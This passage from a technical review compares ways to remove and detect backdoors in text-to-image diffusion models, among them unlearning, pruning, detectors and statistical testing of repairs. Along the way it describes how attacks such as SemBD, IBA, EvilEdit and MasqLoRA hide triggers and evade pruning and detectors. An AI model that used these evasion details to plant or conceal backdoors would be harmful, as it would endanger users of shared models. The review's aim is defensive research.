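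where $z_t$ comes from a clean picture and $c_{tr}$ from that picture's caption with the trigger added. TNC-Detox uses the same loss with pictures from another model.

Finetune reversal and SKD-CAG have nearly the same goal. Many combinations of picture and noise could have produced a given noisy latent, so even a perfect model can only predict the average noise, $\bar{\epsilon}$. The expected loss of finetune reversal therefore splits into two parts:

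$$\mathbb{E}\,\| \epsilon_\theta - \epsilon \|_2^2 = \| \epsilon_\theta - \bar{\epsilon} \|_2^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\| \bar{\epsilon} - \epsilon \|_2^2$$

The second part doesn't depend on the model, so training can only reduce the first, by moving the prediction towards $\bar{\epsilon}$. SKD-CAG's teacher supplies an estimate of $\bar{\epsilon}$ directly. If the average is 0.3 at some location, finetune reversal might train towards 0.9 in one example and −0.3 in the next, while SKD-CAG trains towards about 0.3 each time. SKD-CAG's updates should therefore be steadier, and it should need fewer of them.

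Finetune reversal moves the model's output for triggered prompts towards the photographs in the training set, whereas SKD-CAG moves it towards the images the model already generates.

### Results on the same two backdoors

The SKD-CAG and SAU papers use the same BadT2I backdoors and report identical figures for the comparison methods in the patch test, so they count as one experiment. The epoch counts are also from that test.

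| Method | Epochs | Patch: removal accuracy | Patch: CLIP-IQA | Style: removal accuracy | Style: CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | Not reported | 0.6496 | Not reported | 0.7016 |
| Finetune reversal | 200 | 97% | 0.6735 | 81% | 0.6374 |
| Concept Erasure | 400 | 20% | 0.5843 | 59% | 0.7139 |
| SKD-CAG, Gaussian noise | 75 | 100% | 0.6891 | 85% | 0.7135 |
| SKD-CAG, black image | 75 | 98% | 0.7071 | 93% | 0.7162 |
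| SAU | Not reported | 100% | 0.7023 | Not reported | Not reported |

On patches, finetune reversal is nearly as good as the specialised methods. It failed on three of 100 prompts, while the best version of SKD-CAG failed on none. If the two methods were equally reliable, all three failures would fall on the same method about a quarter of the time, so this test isn't enough to show that either is more reliable.

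The difference on the style backdoor is more convincing. SKD-CAG with a black image left 7 pictures in black and white and finetune reversal left 19, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Finetune reversal was also the only method that reduced image quality on this backdoor, from 0.7016 to 0.6374. This may be because it trains the model to imitate the everyday snapshots in MS-COCO, which may score lower than the model's own more polished images.

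SKD-CAG also needs less computation. A backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. One update therefore takes as much as about three forward passes in finetune reversal and about four in SKD-CAG, because the teacher needs its own forward pass. If an epoch contains the same number of pictures in both, finetune reversal used the equivalent of about 600 forward passes per picture over 200 epochs, and SKD-CAG used about 300 over 75 epochs. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues don't report how finetune reversal performs after 75 epochs, so some of its 200 may have been unnecessary.

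These results support using SKD-CAG rather than finetune reversal against style backdoors, or when the defender has no clean images they trust. Against a patch backdoor, a defender with suitable images would lose little by using finetune reversal, which is simpler.

### Why Concept Erasure did badly

Concept Erasure is an earlier method by several of the researchers who developed UCE. It trains the model to steer away from a concept, using the difference between its predictions with and without that concept. For a trigger, the target is usually written as

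$$\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t, \varnothing) - \eta \big( \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t, c_{tr}) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t, \varnothing) \big)$$

where $\theta_0$ are the weights before the repair, $c_{tr}$ now stands for the trigger alone, and $\eta$ sets the strength. This is the guidance formula with the sign reversed.

Suppose that at one point inside the patch, the model predicts 0.2 for an empty prompt and 0.9 for the trigger. With $\eta = 1$, the target is $0.2 - 0.7 = -0.5$. The correct prediction for a castle on a hill might be 0.3, so training moves the model past it. The target is the opposite of the patch rather than the scene that the patch covers. The trigger also changes the prediction slightly elsewhere in the picture, and the formula reverses those changes too. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues found that the method affected the entire image and blurred it.

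The same reasoning may explain why Concept Erasure did better on the black-and-white backdoor. The opposite of a shift towards grey is a shift towards stronger colour, which is roughly what the defender wants.

Longer training did not help on patches.

| Epochs | Removal accuracy | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not reported | 0.6496 |
| 200 | 9% | 0.5914 |
| 400 | 20% | 0.5843 |
| 600 | 13% | 0.5875 |

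The 9% may not reflect any removal. In BadT2I's original tests, between 1% and 12% of triggered prompts failed to produce the patch without a repair. The fall from 20% to 13% is small enough to be chance.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues describe a trade-off in which short training leaves quality unchanged and long training damages it, but their figures show that nearly all of the loss in quality had happened by epoch 200 and that the next 400 epochs barely changed it. This suggests the target is wrong, since more training towards a wrong target would probably not restore the scene.

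### Pruning in image classifiers

Neither Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues nor Jha and colleagues compared their method with pruning, so any comparison has to be indirect, using results for other attacks and often for other kinds of model.

Pruning was first used as a defence against backdoors in classifiers. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, studied three backdoored networks: a face recogniser whose trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, a spoken-digit recogniser whose trigger was a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign recogniser that misclassified signs with a sticky note on them.

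Some neurons in these networks were active when the trigger was present but dormant (outputting zero) on clean inputs. A defender can find dormant neurons without knowing the trigger by running clean inputs through the network and recording each neuron's average output. Liu and colleagues removed neurons from the last convolutional layer one at a time, starting with the least active, and stopped when accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by more than four percentage points.

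Pruning first removed neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activated, which changed nothing. It then removed neurons that only the backdoor used, and attack success fell sharply while clean accuracy held. After that, pruning began to reduce clean accuracy too. The sharp fall in attack success came only after the defender had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, so these classifiers had much spare capacity.

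Dormant neurons also help explain why clean fine-tuning can fail. Training changes a neuron's weights only if the neuron is active on at least one training example, so fine-tuning on clean inputs that never activate the backdoor's neurons leaves those weights unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore combined the two defences, pruning first and then fine-tuning on clean data. The table gives the attack success rate.

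| Classifier | No defence | Pruning | Clean fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

The combination reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic sign figures stay high partly because any wrong label there counts as a successful attack.

Clean fine-tuning alone completely removed the backdoor for faces, which doesn't fit this explanation. Fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, which clean and triggered inputs share, and those changes may have altered the signals that reached the backdoor's neurons.

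Backdoors often occupy neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs, but an attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into the neurons the model uses for clean inputs and leave the dormant ones as decoys. When Liu and colleagues tried this on the face network, pruning did not weaken the backdoor until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Fine-tuning after pruning still removed the backdoor, because clean inputs now activated the neurons that carried it.

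### Whether the separation exists in an image generator

Backdoors are probably harder to separate from normal behavior in text-to-image models than in classifiers. A classifier's backdoor only has to switch one label for another, whereas an image generator's has to draw the attacker's content, which the model can often draw already. BadT2I's dog-to-cat backdoor presumably uses the same parts of the U-Net that draw cats for normal prompts, so pruning them would make the model worse at drawing cats in general. A backdoor that adds a patch to the image is a better candidate for pruning because drawing the patch serves no other purpose.

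EvilEdit presents a different difficulty because it changes the matrices that produce keys and values for every token in every prompt, and these are never dormant. Liu and colleagues also point out that all their networks were convolutional and used ReLU, which sets negative values to exactly zero, so they could not be sure the defence would work on other designs. Stable Diffusion's U-Net mostly uses smoother functions, so few of its neurons would output exactly zero.

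Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, tested a more elaborate method called adversarial neuron pruning on a diffusion model. It removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to adversarial perturbations, on the assumption that they are closely tied to the backdoor.

The diffusion model in this test was meant to protect a classifier by adding noise to each incoming picture and then removing it, which erases small malicious changes. Unlike Stable Diffusion, it took no prompts and drew no new scenes. The trigger was a faint pattern in the incoming picture, and the attack succeeded if the classifier gave the cleaned picture the attacker's chosen label.

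Pruning stopped the attack only by making the classifier inaccurate on clean pictures, even though the defender had the full clean dataset. Clean accuracy, normally about 89%, was below 25% by the time attack success had fallen below 20%. With a higher learning rate, attack success approached zero and clean accuracy fell to about 10%, which is no better than guessing if the pictures come from CIFAR-10, the ten-class dataset used by default in these experiments.

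Li and colleagues attribute this to entanglement between the backdoor and the model's normal denoising. In their attack, the model learns to reproduce triggered pictures faithfully, just as it does clean ones, so that the trigger pattern survives the cleaning and fools the classifier. The backdoor and normal denoising are therefore almost the same process, and pruning has very little to separate. Backdoors like BadT2I's make the model do something plainly different when the trigger is present, so the result is a reason for caution about pruning diffusion models but only weak evidence about text triggers.

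### Pruning against triggers in the noise

Pruning worked much better in *Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to models that take no prompt and have triggers in the starting noise. The defender first reconstructs a trigger by searching for a pattern that makes the model's pictures unusually alike, then uses it to decide what to prune.

The method removes whole channels. A channel is one of the parallel sets of features inside a layer, together with the weights that produce it. To estimate how much channel $i$ matters for a set of inputs $X$, Jiang and colleagues calculate

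$$I_i(X) = \sum_k \left| \theta_{ik} \sum_{t > t_0} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t(X)}{\partial \theta_{ik}} \right|$$

where $\theta_{ik}$ is the channel's $k$-th weight and $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the denoising loss at step $t$. Each term approximates how much the loss would change if that weight were zero. They set $t_0$ to 950 out of 1,000, so only the noisiest steps count, although other values worked about as well.

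The defender calculates this score once for triggered inputs and once for clean ones, and prunes the channels whose triggered score exceeds their clean score by the most. Suppose a channel has the weights (0.5, −0.2). On triggered inputs the gradients are (0.4, 1.0), so its score is $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$. On clean inputs they are (0.02, 0.05), so its score is $0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02$. The difference of 0.38 makes this channel a good candidate for pruning. A channel that scored 0.4 on both would be kept, even if the backdoor relied on it heavily.

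Jiang and colleagues compared this rule with Diff-Pruning, which removes the channels that matter least for clean pictures and ignores the trigger. They increased the amount of pruning for each method until the backdoor was gone.

| | Diff-Pruning | Diff-Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Channels removed per layer | 5–13% | 1–2% |
| Rise in FID on clean pictures | 4.4–8.5 | 2.8–4.1 |

Knowing even the approximate trigger lets the defender remove far less of the network. Diff-Pruning left the backdoor largely intact when it removed only 2% of the channels. Diff-Cleanse also worked when the reconstructed trigger activated the backdoor poorly, and when the attacker had trained the model to respond as similarly as possible to clean and triggered noise.

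Pruning also worked better when Jiang and colleagues removed whole channels than when they set trigger-sensitive parts of the network to zero and kept its structure. After zeroing, the backdoor often came back during fine-tuning. In one example, the attacker's picture began to appear even without the trigger.

The fine-tuning after pruning resembles SKD-CAG in using the backdoored model as the teacher. Besides the ordinary loss, it has a term that keeps the pruned model's predictions close to the backdoored model's on clean inputs. Adding this term improved image quality in every comparison. The backdoored model can also generate the training images, so the defender needs no real ones. On models trained on CIFAR-10, pruning took about a minute and fine-tuning about 40 minutes, compared with 18 to 51 hours to train a new model.

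Jiang and colleagues left out text triggers because they thought defenders could catch them by checking the text encoder or the distribution of generated images. That is too optimistic, since BadT2I and EvilEdit leave the encoder untouched. Their pruning rule could still be useful for text triggers. A defender who knows the trigger could calculate the two scores from triggered and clean prompts without having to reconstruct it. Testing this on the BadT2I models from the SKD-CAG experiments would directly compare pruning with unlearning.

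These experiments also favoured pruning, because the models were much simpler than Stable Diffusion and most of the attacks produced one fixed picture that had little in common with the model's normal output.

### A text backdoor that survives both

Chen and colleagues tested both clean fine-tuning and pruning on a text-to-image model. Their attack, SemBD, uses a prompt's meaning as its trigger, regardless of the wording. For example, any sentence about a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard can make the model draw an unrelated scene, such as an astronaut on a horse. Like EvilEdit, SemBD changes the key and value matrices.

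Attack success stayed above 90% throughout two runs that fine-tuned a backdoored Stable Diffusion 1.5 on clean data, one training all the weights and the other training a LoRA adapter. This shows that a backdoor can survive the ordinary fine-tuning that many users do after downloading a model. The runs are a weaker test of fine-tuning as a deliberate defence, because the training data consisted of captioned pictures of Pokémon, and a defender trying to remove an unknown backdoor would choose more varied data.

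The pruning results come from the same model. The last two columns show performance on clean prompts, including the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

| Share pruned | Attack success | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 23.83 | 25.32 |
| 10% | 98% | 27.06 | 24.49 |
| 20% | 100% | 27.16 | 24.13 |
| 30% | 97% | 27.26 | 23.23 |
| 40% | 63% | 29.52 | 21.89 |
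| 50% | 0% | 47.53 | 17.36 |
| 70% | 0% | 35.46 | 20.58 |
| 90% | 0% | 64.48 | 16.42 |

Light pruning made the pictures slightly worse and had no effect on the backdoor. Pruning 50% disabled the backdoor, but it also doubled FID and lowered the CLIP score to 17.36. That score is about halfway between the score for pictures that fit their prompts and the score of about 10 that a clean model's pictures get when compared with the attacker's unrelated target text.

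The attack success rate of zero does not by itself show that pruning removed the backdoor, because a model that can no longer follow ordinary prompts properly may fail to draw the astronaut for that reason alone. The scores are unexpectedly better at 70% pruning than at 50%, so the figures for heavy pruning may not be very stable.

This is the opposite of what happened in the face classifier, where the backdoor disappeared before clean accuracy suffered. It fits the idea that a backdoor in the key and value matrices does not use separate neurons. But Chen and colleagues tested pruning and fine-tuning separately, and Liu and colleagues' main finding was that the two work best together. Fine-tuning might have restored some of the quality lost at 40% or 50% pruning. Chen and colleagues also did not try a pruning rule like Diff-Cleanse's, which looks for the channels that respond to the trigger.

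SemBD would be difficult for SKD-CAG too. Its trigger is the whole request, so removing it from the prompt leaves the teacher model with nothing to generate. Finetune reversal doesn't have this problem. An accurately captioned real photograph of a cat chasing a butterfly is both an ordinary clean example and a triggered prompt paired with the right picture. Clean fine-tuning and finetune reversal are therefore the same procedure for this backdoor, provided the training data include the scene. The Pokémon pictures almost certainly didn't include it. A defender could collect photographs of the scene if they knew what it was, but would otherwise need a dataset broad enough to contain it by chance.

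## Testing whether the backdoor is gone

A sensible order for testing a repaired model is to start with triggered prompts, then try variants and parts of the trigger, clean prompts, and prompts close to the attacker's target, and finally repeat the tests after some further training. Images being compared should be generated from the same starting noise. They should also use the guidance scale that the model will have in service, because guidance magnifies any remaining effect of the trigger.

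### Triggered prompts

The defender adds the trigger to a few hundred varied captions, then generates one picture from each caption with the unrepaired model and another with the repaired model. Without the unrepaired model's pictures for comparison, a backdoor that never worked reliably would make the repair look more effective than it was.

If the attacker's content still appears in most pictures, the repair has probably changed the wrong component, such as the U-Net when the backdoor is in the text encoder. If it appears only occasionally, more training on triggered prompts may be enough.

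The attacker's content can also disappear without the requested picture coming back. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) describes this problem in language models, where gradient ascent may only shift the trigger's influence to other classes. Similarly, in an image generator, UCE's repair of the EvilEdit model removed the zebras without bringing back the dogs. The defender should therefore generate each picture with and without the trigger and check that both show the same scene. If the trigger includes a word the user needs, the defender has to compare the repaired model's picture with a clean model's picture for the full prompt.

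### Variants and parts of the trigger

A model can learn to ignore a trigger in the prompts used for the repair and still respond to it in other prompts. In the BlackMirror paper, Li and colleagues placed EvilEdit's trigger phrases in prompts with different wording and settings, and the backdoor kept working. Chew and colleagues found that the same attack hardly worked in long captions, so the defender should test both short and long prompts. Other useful test prompts put the trigger in different positions, include only one of its words, or replace it with a close synonym.

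Tests of incomplete triggers can follow the method of Chen and colleagues. Their attack, SemBD, plants a backdoor that activates on a meaning with four parts: a subject, an action, an object and a scene. They removed parts of this meaning from prompts and counted how often the backdoor still activated, using 100 prompts of each kind.

| Missing from the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
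|---|---|---|
| Subject | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object | 3.0% | 0% |
| Scene | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two parts | 0% | 2.0% |
| Three parts | 0% | 0% |

The attackers had trained these unrepaired models not to respond to incomplete triggers, but some incomplete prompts still activated the backdoor more than a third of the time on the larger model.

If variants of the trigger still activate the backdoor, the repair has suppressed one form of the trigger without breaking the association behind it. The defender can add those variants to the training prompts, but should then test the new repair on variants that were not used in training.

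### Clean prompts and prompts near the target

Images generated from ordinary captions show whether the repair has damaged the rest of the model. The captions should include normal uses of the trigger's words, such as "beautiful garden" after a repair for "beautiful dog". If these images get worse, the defender can train for less time or, with a concept editor, add the affected words to the list of concepts to preserve.

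The defender should then prompt for the attacker's content directly, with prompts such as "a zebra" or "a black and white photo of a bridge". If the model can no longer draw it, either the repair has erased the concept or the attack had already weakened it through semantic drift. The defender can tell which by running the same prompts on the unrepaired model.

Testing prompts related to the trigger also matters, because the attacker's content can appear in their images. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to draw a cat for "cool car". When they made this association too strong, the plain word "car" began to produce cats as well. If a repaired model does this, the defender has to correct its response to related words as well as to the trigger.

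### Repeating the tests after further training

Users often fine-tune a model after downloading it, and this can revive a backdoor that a repair has only suppressed. Jiang and colleagues saw this in models that take no prompts, where the repair had set trigger-sensitive parts of the network to zero. The defender should therefore fine-tune a copy of the repaired model on ordinary captioned pictures and run the triggered prompts again.

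If the attacker's content returns, the repair left enough of the backdoor in the weights for harmless training to restore it. The model is then unsafe to pass on, even if it works well now. None of the SKD-CAG or SAU experiments described so far included this step.

### How many prompts are enough

Suppose that a repaired model still produces the attacker's content on a share $p$ of triggered prompts. The chance that $n$ prompts all give clean pictures is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

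$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 100 prompts, $p$ is about 3%, so even if every result is clean, the backdoor could still work about once in 33 attempts. The defender needs 299 clean results in a row to get the limit below 1%, and nearly 3,000 to get it below 0.1%. The table gives the limits for some typical results, including tests with a few failures.

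| Prompts | Pictures with the attacker's content | Highest plausible attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3 | 7.6% |
| 100 | 7 | 12.7% |

Small tests miss many faulty repairs. A model whose backdoor still has a 1% attack success rate would pass a 100-prompt test 37% of the time. Larger tests are practical, since generating 300 images takes 70 minutes at 14 seconds each, the speed in the T2IShield experiments.

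The calculation assumes the prompts are a random sample of those the model will be given. Three hundred pictures from five captions are a much weaker test than one picture from each of 300 captions. A clean result on everyday MS-COCO captions is also only weak evidence of a clean result on the long, stylised prompts many users write.

### What 100 prompts show about attention guidance

The same caution applies to comparisons between methods. On the patch backdoor, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues report 100 clean pictures out of 100 for SKD-CAG with Gaussian noise and 97 for SKD, which has no attention guidance. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a gap at least this large would be about 0.25 by Fisher's exact test, so the difference could easily be chance. With 200 prompts each and the same failure rates, SKD would have six failures and SKD-CAG none, and the probability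 would fall to 0.03.

| Comparison | Clean pictures out of 100 | Fisher's p |
|---|---|---|
| Patch: SKD-CAG (Gaussian noise) and SKD | 100 and 97 | 0.25 |
| Style: SKD-CAG (black image) and SKD | 93 and 90 | 0.61 |
| Style: SKD and finetune reversal | 90 and 81 | 0.11 |
| Style: SKD-CAG (black image) and finetune reversal | 93 and 81 | 0.02 |

The removal counts therefore provide no good evidence that attention guidance helps. They may even make it look better than it is, because each comparison uses whichever of the three guided versions did best on that backdoor, and choosing after seeing the test results tends to favour the luckiest version.

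Only the 12-picture gap between SKD-CAG and finetune reversal is hard to attribute to chance, and it does not show how much of the advantage comes from the guidance. These tests account only for chance in the choice of prompts. Repeating the repair with a different random order of training examples might also change the counts, but Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues report only one figure for each version.

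### What the metrics miss

The SKD-CAG paper does not mention hiding from its human raters which method produced each picture. A rater who hopes a method works may count ambiguous pictures in its favour. This risk is small when raters look for a bright patch in a corner, but larger when they judge style. For example, one of the sample prompts is "Starry night sky", and raters could reasonably disagree about whether a dark, nearly colourless sky is black and white.

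Raters see the pictures in random order without knowing the model, the method or whether the prompt had a trigger. The set should also include pictures from the unrepaired model and from clean prompts, to show how often raters miss the attacker's content or see it where there is none. At least two people should rate each picture so that the defender can measure how often they agree. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), a paper on backdoors in a newer type of image generator, reports 48,000 human ratings over 12 scenarios, an average of two per picture.

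Software could do much of this checking for BadT2I's two backdoors. A grey pixel has equal amounts of red, green and blue, so a program can measure how much colour a picture contains. It can also compare the top-left corner with the known patch.

CLIP-IQA can rise even as pictures match the intended scenes less closely, as happened with SKD on the patch backdoor. A defender can also use the CLIP score to check whether pictures match their prompts. LPIPS is another option. It uses the features of an image-recognition network to estimate how different two pictures look to a person. Lyu and colleagues used it to compare pictures made from the same prompt and starting noise, one with a benign adapter and the other with a backdoored one. The equivalent for a repair is to compare the repaired model's picture for a prompt containing the trigger with the unrepaired model's picture for the same prompt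 without it.

FID may barely change even when a repair seriously damages a few concepts. Suppose a repair ruins every picture of a dog, and dogs appear in 1% of the test captions. The average features of the whole set then move only a hundredth as far as they would if every picture were damaged in the same way. FID squares this distance, so the damage adds only a ten-thousandth as much to that part of the score. The defender can avoid the problem by scoring pictures separately for the trigger's own words, the attacker's target and closely related subjects.

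### Comparing the repair with a never-poisoned twin

Even a good metric can mislead if the defender measures only the backdoored model before and after the repair. The change combines the effect of removing the backdoor with whatever the same procedure would do to any model. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, propose a control that helps to tell them apart. They train a twin with the same settings and the same data, except that the original examples replace the poisoned ones. They then run the same defence on both models. If $Q$ is accuracy on clean inputs and $D$ is the defence, the two costs are

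$$\text{reported cost} = Q(\theta_{pois}) - Q(D(\theta_{pois})), \qquad \text{tare} = Q(\theta_{twin}) - Q(D(\theta_{twin}))$$

where $\theta_{pois}$ and $\theta_{twin}$ are the backdoored model and its twin. The tare takes its name from the weight of an empty container, which a shopkeeper subtracts from the reading on the scales.

In one set of tests, fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of the backdoored classifier by 1.01 percentage points and that of its backdoor-free twin by only 0.13. I-BAU, an unlearning method, lowered the backdoored classifier's accuracy by 3.85 points and the twin's by 5.70, even though the twin had no backdoor to remove.

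The control also revealed accuracy gains unrelated to removing the backdoor. For three of the sixteen attacks in BackdoorBench, a widely used benchmark, a faulty training schedule left the backdoored classifiers undertrained, so fine-tuning raised their accuracy and made the defence seem harmless or even beneficial. Xu and colleagues found that for one of these attacks, WaNet, three defences raised the twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. After they corrected the schedule, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points.

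They ran these experiments on small image classifiers (ResNet-18, PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG19-BN) trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also made an exploratory check on language models but base no claims on it. They did not test diffusion models, and the control measures a defence's side effects, not whether it removed the backdoor.

A clean twin would still be useful for SKD-CAG, whose repaired models all had higher CLIP-IQA scores than the backdoored one. A suitable twin would be Stable Diffusion 1.4 fine-tuned in the same way as the BadT2I model, but only on ordinary captions and pictures. If SKD-CAG raised the twin's score by a similar amount, the improvement would come from the extra training, not from removing the backdoor.

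The control works less well for TNC-Detox, which trains the model to denoise the attacker's pictures badly. With a twin, only ordinary pictures would be available in their place, so the damage to the twin would overstate the damage the repair normally does.

A defender who downloaded a backdoored model can't build an exact clean counterpart without the attacker's training data. Xu and colleagues suggest instead using a separately trained clean model that used the same settings. The official release of Stable Diffusion is an easier but less exact substitute, because it has not had the attacker's additional training.

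### What the main experiments leave untested

The evidence for SKD-CAG and SAU comes from one model, Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2022), and two backdoors from the BadT2I family of attacks. Wang and colleagues tested TNC-Detox on three families of attack and two models, but researchers have since described attacks that differ more fundamentally.

To remove a semantic trigger such as SemBD's, a defence has to change how the model responds to a whole range of sentences without weakening its ability to draw the things they mention. The test needs paraphrases that the repair did not use. Chen and colleagues, who developed SemBD, tested it against detectors, fine-tuning and pruning, but not against an unlearning method. The table shows how often each detector flagged prompts in their tests. The clean model column gives the false alarm rate.

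| Detector | Clean model | SemBD | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 9.8% | 12.0% | 83.0% |
| UFID | 18.7% | 20.1% | 25.7% |
| T2IShield, Frobenius | 11.4% | 25.8% | 4.0% |
| T2IShield, covariance | 5.4% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Except for T2IShield's Frobenius test, the detectors flagged SemBD's prompts about as often as clean ones, or less often. This is partly because SemBD's target scenes contain several objects, which spreads the model's attention. When Chen and colleagues gave the attack a target with a single object, T2IShield's two tests flagged 100% and 98% of triggered prompts, but the tests' overall accuracy was only 80% and 88%, which suggests many false alarms.

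IBA uses a sentence structure as its trigger and aims to keep attention maps normal. *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that T2IShield and UFID flagged at most 3% of its triggered prompts. The same detectors flagged 6% to 15% of prompts given to a clean model. NaviT2I's 83% in the table shows that measurements other than attention maps can still expose the attack.

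SKD-CAG's attention loss would have little to correct in such a model. SKD-CAG also trains only the U-Net, whereas IBA changes the text encoder. Restoring a clean encoder is more promising, but Zhang and colleagues did not test any removal method.

MasqLoRA, the attack by Lyu and colleagues, puts the backdoor in a separate LoRA file that changes both the text encoder and the U-Net. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with one backdoored object adapter loaded, and still 91.6% of the time with four loaded together. A defence has to repair the adapter itself, or the backdoor will return whenever users load the file into a clean model. The tests should also cover the base models and other adapters that users are likely to combine with the repaired adapter.

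Published defences against MasqLoRA only detect it. In tests by Li and colleagues, NDDL detected it with 98.2% accuracy and NaviT2I with 91.3%. Lyu and colleagues argue that testing prompts one by one takes too many resources when auditing large numbers of shared adapters. They suggest comparing the model's similarity scores for pairs such as "car" and "cool car" with and without the adapter. In their example, a benign adapter barely changed the similarity, while the backdoored one made it fall sharply.

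If a model has several text encoders, each one needs to be checked. Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, studied Stable Diffusion 3, which combines two CLIP encoders with a larger language model, T5-XXL. Which encoders an attack needs depends on its target.

| Attacker's target | Smallest set of encoders that works as well as all three | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced object | The larger CLIP encoder | 100% |
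| Style | Both CLIP encoders | 100% |
| Changed action | Both CLIP encoders | 76% |
| Whole scene | All three | 98% |

The whole-scene attack still worked on 70% of prompts when only the two CLIP encoders were backdoored, so a defender who cleaned only T5-XXL would probably leave most of that backdoor working. A sound repair would compare every encoder with its official version and restore any that differ.

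Chen, Jeong and colleagues did not test defences. The closest published result covers only detection. For a Rickrolling backdoor in Stable Diffusion 3.5, Li and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 91.2% for NDDL, 83.8% for NaviT2I and 42.2% for UFID.

Some newer image generators are autoregressive models, which build a picture from a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes text. *Token by Token, Compromised* presents attacks on these models. They don't predict noise as diffusion models do, so SKD-CAG and TNC-Detox would need a different training loss before anyone could test them on autoregressive models.
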